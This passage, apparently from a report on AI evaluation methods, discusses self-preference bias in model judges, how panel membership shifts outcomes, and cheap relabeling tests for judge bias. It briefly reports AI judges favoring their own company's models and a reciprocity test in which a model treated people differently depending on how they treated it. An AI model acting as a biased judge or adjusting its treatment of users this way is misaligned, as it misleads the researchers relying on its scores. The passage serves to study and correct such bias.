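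Using one judge from each company is fairer, but the judges' biases cancel only if they are equal. They were not equal in Popov's second experiment, where averaging the three judges' scores would still have left Gemini's texts about 0.18 points too high and Claude's about 0.09 points too low. Texts from a company with no judge on the panel would have been neither favored nor penalized.

The choice of judges on a panel can change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of all four model families with panels in which one judge came from the same family as one of the two candidates, and 18.5% of the outcomes changed. They recommend reporting how results change with the panel's membership.

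Even with a balanced panel, researchers need people to score some transcripts from every subject model without knowing which model wrote them. Otherwise they can't measure the judges' leniency toward particular models or correct for it.

### Testing a judge for bias

A judge model is easier to test for expectation bias than a person. The veterinary students might have recognized a recording if it had been replayed unaltered, but a judge model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones does not have this problem. A researcher can therefore give it the same transcript hundreds of times and change only the label.

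The test costs little enough to run routinely. Popov's first experiment cost about $36. The second produced 25,920 scores for $47.66 in 20 hours, much of it spent waiting between requests. A laboratory could run the same test on its own transcripts and rubric, using prompts that state opposite hypotheses as well as prompts that name different authors. A panel of people could not score the same material so many times without remembering it.

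Researchers can also look for bias by reading a judge's explanations for its scores. *Petri Bloom and sycophantic guilt* describes a test for reciprocity, the tendency of an AI to treat people differently depending on how they have treated it. The author read the transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that scored high on this trait and found that the judge's explanations mostly cited confessions the model made when the user later asked it to reflect. The judge was counting what the model said about its conduct as evidence of the trait. Explanations are less useful for finding favoritism, because a judge that scores Claude leniently may justify the score without mentioning Claude.

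A good result applies only to the version of the judge that researchers tested. Opus 4.6 showed almost no favoritism in Anthropic's test, but its successor, Opus 4.7, showed favoritism. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists no self-preference test, so a laboratory using Opus 5 as a judge would need to run its own.
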